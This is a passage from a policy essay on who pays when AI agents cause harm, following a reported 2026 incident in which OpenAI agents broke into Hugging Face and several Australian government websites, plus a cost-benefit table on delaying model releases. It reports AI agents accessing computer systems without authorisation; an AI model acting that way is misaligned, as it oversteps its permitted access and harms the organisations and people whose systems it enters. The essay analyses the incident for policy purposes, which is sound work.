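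A training run is harder for a regulator to see than a product launch. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, recommended at a Senate hearing that Congress require evaluations during development and internal use, Roll Call reported. The evaluators could also confirm that the developer had liability cover.

### Who has paid since

OpenAI has not announced any compensation for Hugging Face, and neither has Hugging Face. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and a full record of what its agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). Delangue is not suing, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). OpenAI did give Hugging Face access to its cybersecurity models through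 a programme for trusted users.

Most of OpenAI's known spending went on its own investigation. By early August it had used 3 million hours of computing on specialised chips. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, valued this at between $4 million and $15 million, though OpenAI may simply have diverted computers from its research. By October it was reviewing 50 petabytes of records for more than $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. At that rate, OpenAI would spend $100 million, the amount Delangue had asked for, in less than seven months.

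In September OpenAI also committed $1 billion to cyberdefence. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools*, describes this as subsidised access to OpenAI's own tools for organisations that run essential services. This might help protect a hospital from future attacks, but it doesn't compensate anyone already harmed.

The review uncovered more victims, including a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, which an OpenAI agent had broken into on 18 June. OpenAI discovered the break-in on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened, by writing to a general public inbox. The government found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) reports that officials could not say, when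 asked, what the response had cost.

Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that OpenAI apologised and admitted it should have notified the Australian government sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI promised to help strengthen the country's cyber defences. By early October it had notified Australia of unauthorised activity on six government websites.

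A lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in doesn't seek money either. On 29 September a New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, asked a California court to bar OpenAI and its agents from accessing computer systems without authorisation. Hugging Face is not a party to the case, which OpenAI calls "completely without merit" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The complaint cites California's AB 316 to stop OpenAI from arguing that its agents acted on their own.

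A funding requirement would have changed little here, because OpenAI could afford to pay. The victims needed a clear rule that it had to pay, and to know that it was responsible. Hugging Face would have had a much stronger claim if the law had made developers liable for harm during internal tests. But for several days it didn't know whom to claim against, and Australia didn't know for almost three months. Stone argues that disclosure must be a legal duty because AI companies hold nearly all the evidence. Forlini reports that Anthropic also found three similar incidents when it searched its own records after the break-in.

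### What it costs to wait

Delaying a useful model can also do harm, because people go without its benefits. In a hypothetical case, a six-month delay would cost the public $1.2 billion in lost benefits, such as cheaper software and faster medical research. The developer would spend the time on safeguards that make a $100 billion disaster less likely in each of the three years that people use the model.

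| Cut in the yearly chance of disaster | Expected loss avoided each year | Expected loss avoided over three years | Net result of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | $100 million | $300 million | Costs $900 million |
| 1 percentage point | $1 billion | $3 billion | Gains $1.8 billion |

Waiting breaks even when the safeguards cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 0.4 percentage points ($1.2 billion ÷ (3 × $100 billion)). People who would pay extra to avoid a catastrophe, as buyers of insurance do, might accept the wait for a smaller cut.

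No existing test can show whether a safeguard cuts the risk of such a rare event by 0.1 points or by 1 point. But a regulator can ask what the developer would do with the six months. If the developer would fix a known way around the model's safeguards, a large cut is at least plausible. If it would spend the time looking for an insurer that asks for no changes, the model would be just as dangerous when released, and the public would have given up $1.2 billion of benefits for a better chance of compensation.

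The calculation also depends on what other developers do. A criminal needs only one capable model, and if Chinese developers are about six months behind, an open-weight rival might appear just as the wait ends. If this halved the benefit of the safeguards, from 1 point to 0.5, the expected loss avoided would fall to $1.5 billion, barely more than the cost of waiting. But the lost benefits would also be smaller if customers could use a rival's model in the meantime. Giving the delayed model to vetted defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos, could reduce the danger from every model, including the Chinese one, because attackers can't exploit flaws that defenders have already fixed.

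The voluntary delays of 2026 seem to have been shorter than six months. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused major training runs for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI hits pause on training in Hugging Face aftermath* (2026), though its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*. OpenAI wrote in August that its security work had come at "significant cost" to its research, but gave no figure. A regulator deciding how long to hold back a model would need such a figure and an estimate of how much safer the delay had made the model.
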